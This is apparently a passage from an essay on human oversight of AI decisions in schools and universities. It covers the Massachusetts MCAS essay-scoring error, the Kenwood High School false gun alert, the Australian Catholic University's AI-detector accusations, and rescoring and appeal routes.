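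The person nearest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. A teacher who approves a wrong mark is easier to blame than those technicians, because she had the essay in front of her and anyone can say she should have read it.

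Elish relies on press coverage and official reports of a few accidents, and leaves legal liability aside. The paper shows that blame can fall on people with little control, but not how often this happens. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society as a person can.

The two views are easier to reconcile if a school separates answering for a mark from taking the blame for it. A teacher can explain and change a mark even if she had no real chance to prevent the error. Spatola warns that an official can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on a machine in practice. A school could avoid this by naming a teacher to deal with questions but taking the blame itself when it gave her 30 seconds per essay.

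### A zero for a good essay in Massachusetts

In summer 2025, Massachusetts sent school districts the preliminary results of its MCAS state tests. An AI had scored the essays, and people had also scored 10% of them as a check. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the essays.

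The teacher could report a score but not change it. The state gives districts a "discrepancy period" in which to raise problems, and the teacher told the principal and district leaders in mid-July, before it ended. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, then re-marked three essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, which might have been ordinary disagreement between markers. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6. For an essay at that level, Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* allots four points to the development of ideas and three to standard English, so the AI had given the essay no points in either category.

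Once the state knew, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state said that a temporary technical issue had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays and was resolved in early August. Families usually get full reports in the autumn. The state also said that the issue affected the scores of one or two students per district on average, across 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

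The 10% check should have given the state an earlier warning. If the sample was random, it would have included about 140 of the faulty essays. Perhaps the sample missed the faulty essays, or perhaps people scored some of them and nobody acted on the mismatches. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. But if the mismatches were already in the sample, the state needed a better way to respond to them more than a larger sample.

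Officials blamed the technical issue, and no teacher seems to have taken any blame. No teacher had approved the scores, so nobody was in the position of Elish's operators. The teacher who found the fault had the essays and a way to report the problem, but wasn't a named reviewer.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though the named reviewers had made the right decision. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that scans images from more than 7,000 security cameras for guns. School safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

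| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

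The "gun" was a bag of chips held by Taki Allen, a student waiting for a lift home after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, as summarised in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, officers with guns drawn ordered Allen and three other teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

People disagree about how obvious the mistake was. Omnilert's spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun, while Allen, who saw it afterwards, told The Baltimore Banner it looked like a bag of chips. The lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's own human reviewers had looked at the image first and missed the error. If so, one group of reviewers passed the alert on and another cancelled it within two minutes.

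The principal, Kate Smith, also received the alert. The district sends alerts and cancellations to administrators "for awareness purposes", but a spokesperson said Smith didn't immediately realise the safety office had cancelled this one, ABC17 News reports. The lawsuit alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

Officially, the district had a human in the loop, because its safety staff had to validate an alert before they called the police. But the district also copied the alert to Smith, which created a second route to the police that bypassed those reviewers and stayed open after they cancelled the alert.

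The district changed its account of Smith's part. A spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol, according to The Baltimore Banner, but the district later said that administrators are expected to deal with the central safety staff directly. The remedies in its October update were reminders, annual training and counselling. The district thus treated the procedure as sound and the failure as that of staff who didn't follow it, which is close to Elish's pattern. The parallel isn't exact, because Smith had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and one call to the safety office would probably have stopped the police response.

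In November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of the vendor's responsibility too. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

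The students' lawyers recommend logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and making dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. These changes would fix the gap more directly than reminders, because they wouldn't depend on a worried principal noticing a second message.

### An AI detector at the Australian Catholic University

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to find plagiarism, added an AI detector in 2023. The detector estimates what percentage of an essay was AI-written and highlights the suspect passages. That April, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) told its staff that wrongful flags were relatively rare but that the result should not be the sole evidence for an allegation. ACU (2023) also noted that students couldn't see the score.

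In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reports that Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. The detector attributed 84% of another student's essay to AI. That student, a trainee paramedic, gave the university dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for the university's evidence, staff sent the same essay without the highlighting.

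The staff had the original work, which a teacher can use to check a mark, but an essay contains little reliable evidence of who wrote it. Drafts and notes are better evidence, and the students had those. Staff asked some students for notes and even their internet search histories, which in effect made the students prove their innocence. The university says it no longer does this.

Accounts differ on how often staff relied on the detector alone. Emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicate that they did so regularly. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. The ABC also saw internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, which Broadley called "substantially overstated". She said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of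 all referrals after investigating them. The share of referred students who were innocent could be higher or lower, because some dismissed cases may have involved cheating that nobody could prove, and some students whom ACU found guilty may have been innocent.

ACU switched the detector off on 17 March 2025, and ACU (2025) told lecturers to supply supporting evidence when they refer a student. According to Bergin, the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Broadley regretted the delays in investigations, but no individual seems to have answered publicly for the accusations. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, said that "the buck stops with the person out the front of the class", but that it shouldn't, because staff knew too little about AI. In the meantime, students suffered most of the harm from the errors.

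### Why one check worked

| | Massachusetts | Kenwood | ACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence that could expose the error** | The student's essay | The camera image | Drafts and notes, which the student held |
| **Authority of whoever checked** | Could report a score but not change it | Could cancel the alert | Could dismiss the case |
| **Route of the correction** | From teacher to district, state and contractor | Did not stop the principal's report to the police | A decision that could take months |
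| **Chance to object before harm** | Yes, through the district | None | Yes, but a student's results could be withheld meanwhile |

The Lowell teacher had the least authority of anyone who checked an output in these cases. So a reviewer doesn't need the power to correct an error herself if she can quickly reach someone who has it. The Kenwood reviewers had full authority to cancel the alert, but even full authority over one system may not help if other people can act on the output without using that system. A school that lets teachers correct an AI's marks should check where else the original marks go, such as a report to parents or a list for the lower set.

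Time also helped, since the Massachusetts scores were preliminary for weeks, while Kenwood had only minutes. Calling the ACU accusations preliminary gave less protection, because the university withheld results while it investigated.

Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because they differ in nearly every other way too. They also can't show how often reviewers succeed, because all three became news when somebody noticed an error or complained, which leaves out every wrong score that nobody questioned. Even the success in Massachusetts may have been partly luck. Teachers in the other affected districts may have noticed wrong scores too, but the published account mentions only the teacher in Lowell.

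### Appeals as a second check

An appeal lets the person who received the decision point out an error the reviewer missed. Students often know things a reviewer doesn't, such as how they wrote an essay, and have a strong reason to speak up. But they can appeal only against errors they know about.

Texas shows how much it matters that schools know they can ask for a person to rescore a test. The state has used an automated engine to score written answers on its state tests since December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the latest rise to superintendents and the media spreading the word. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 requests, about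 one for every five requests.

People had originally given 42% of those scores and the computer 58%, so students need a way to appeal against human markers too. The figures don't show whether people or the computer scored more accurately, because districts chose which answers to send back. But they do suggest that many students in 2024 could have gained from a rescore that no one requested.

It also matters who hears the appeal. ACU students told the ABC that the university ignored or dismissed their complaints about its process. In England and Wales, students can complain to an independent ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an autistic student who received a zero after a panel decided that they had used AI. The ombudsman found that the university hadn't properly considered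 the student's evidence, including their planning for the essay. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) recounts another complaint, in which a student who wasn't a native English speaker told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint and found that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. That question affects every such student at the university, but a panel that looks only at one essay has little reason to ask it.

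An appeal is therefore more useful if the person who hears it can also order a search for similar cases. In Massachusetts, Crocker-Roberge re-marked three essays. If the state had corrected only those three, the other 1,400 or so students would have kept their wrong scores.
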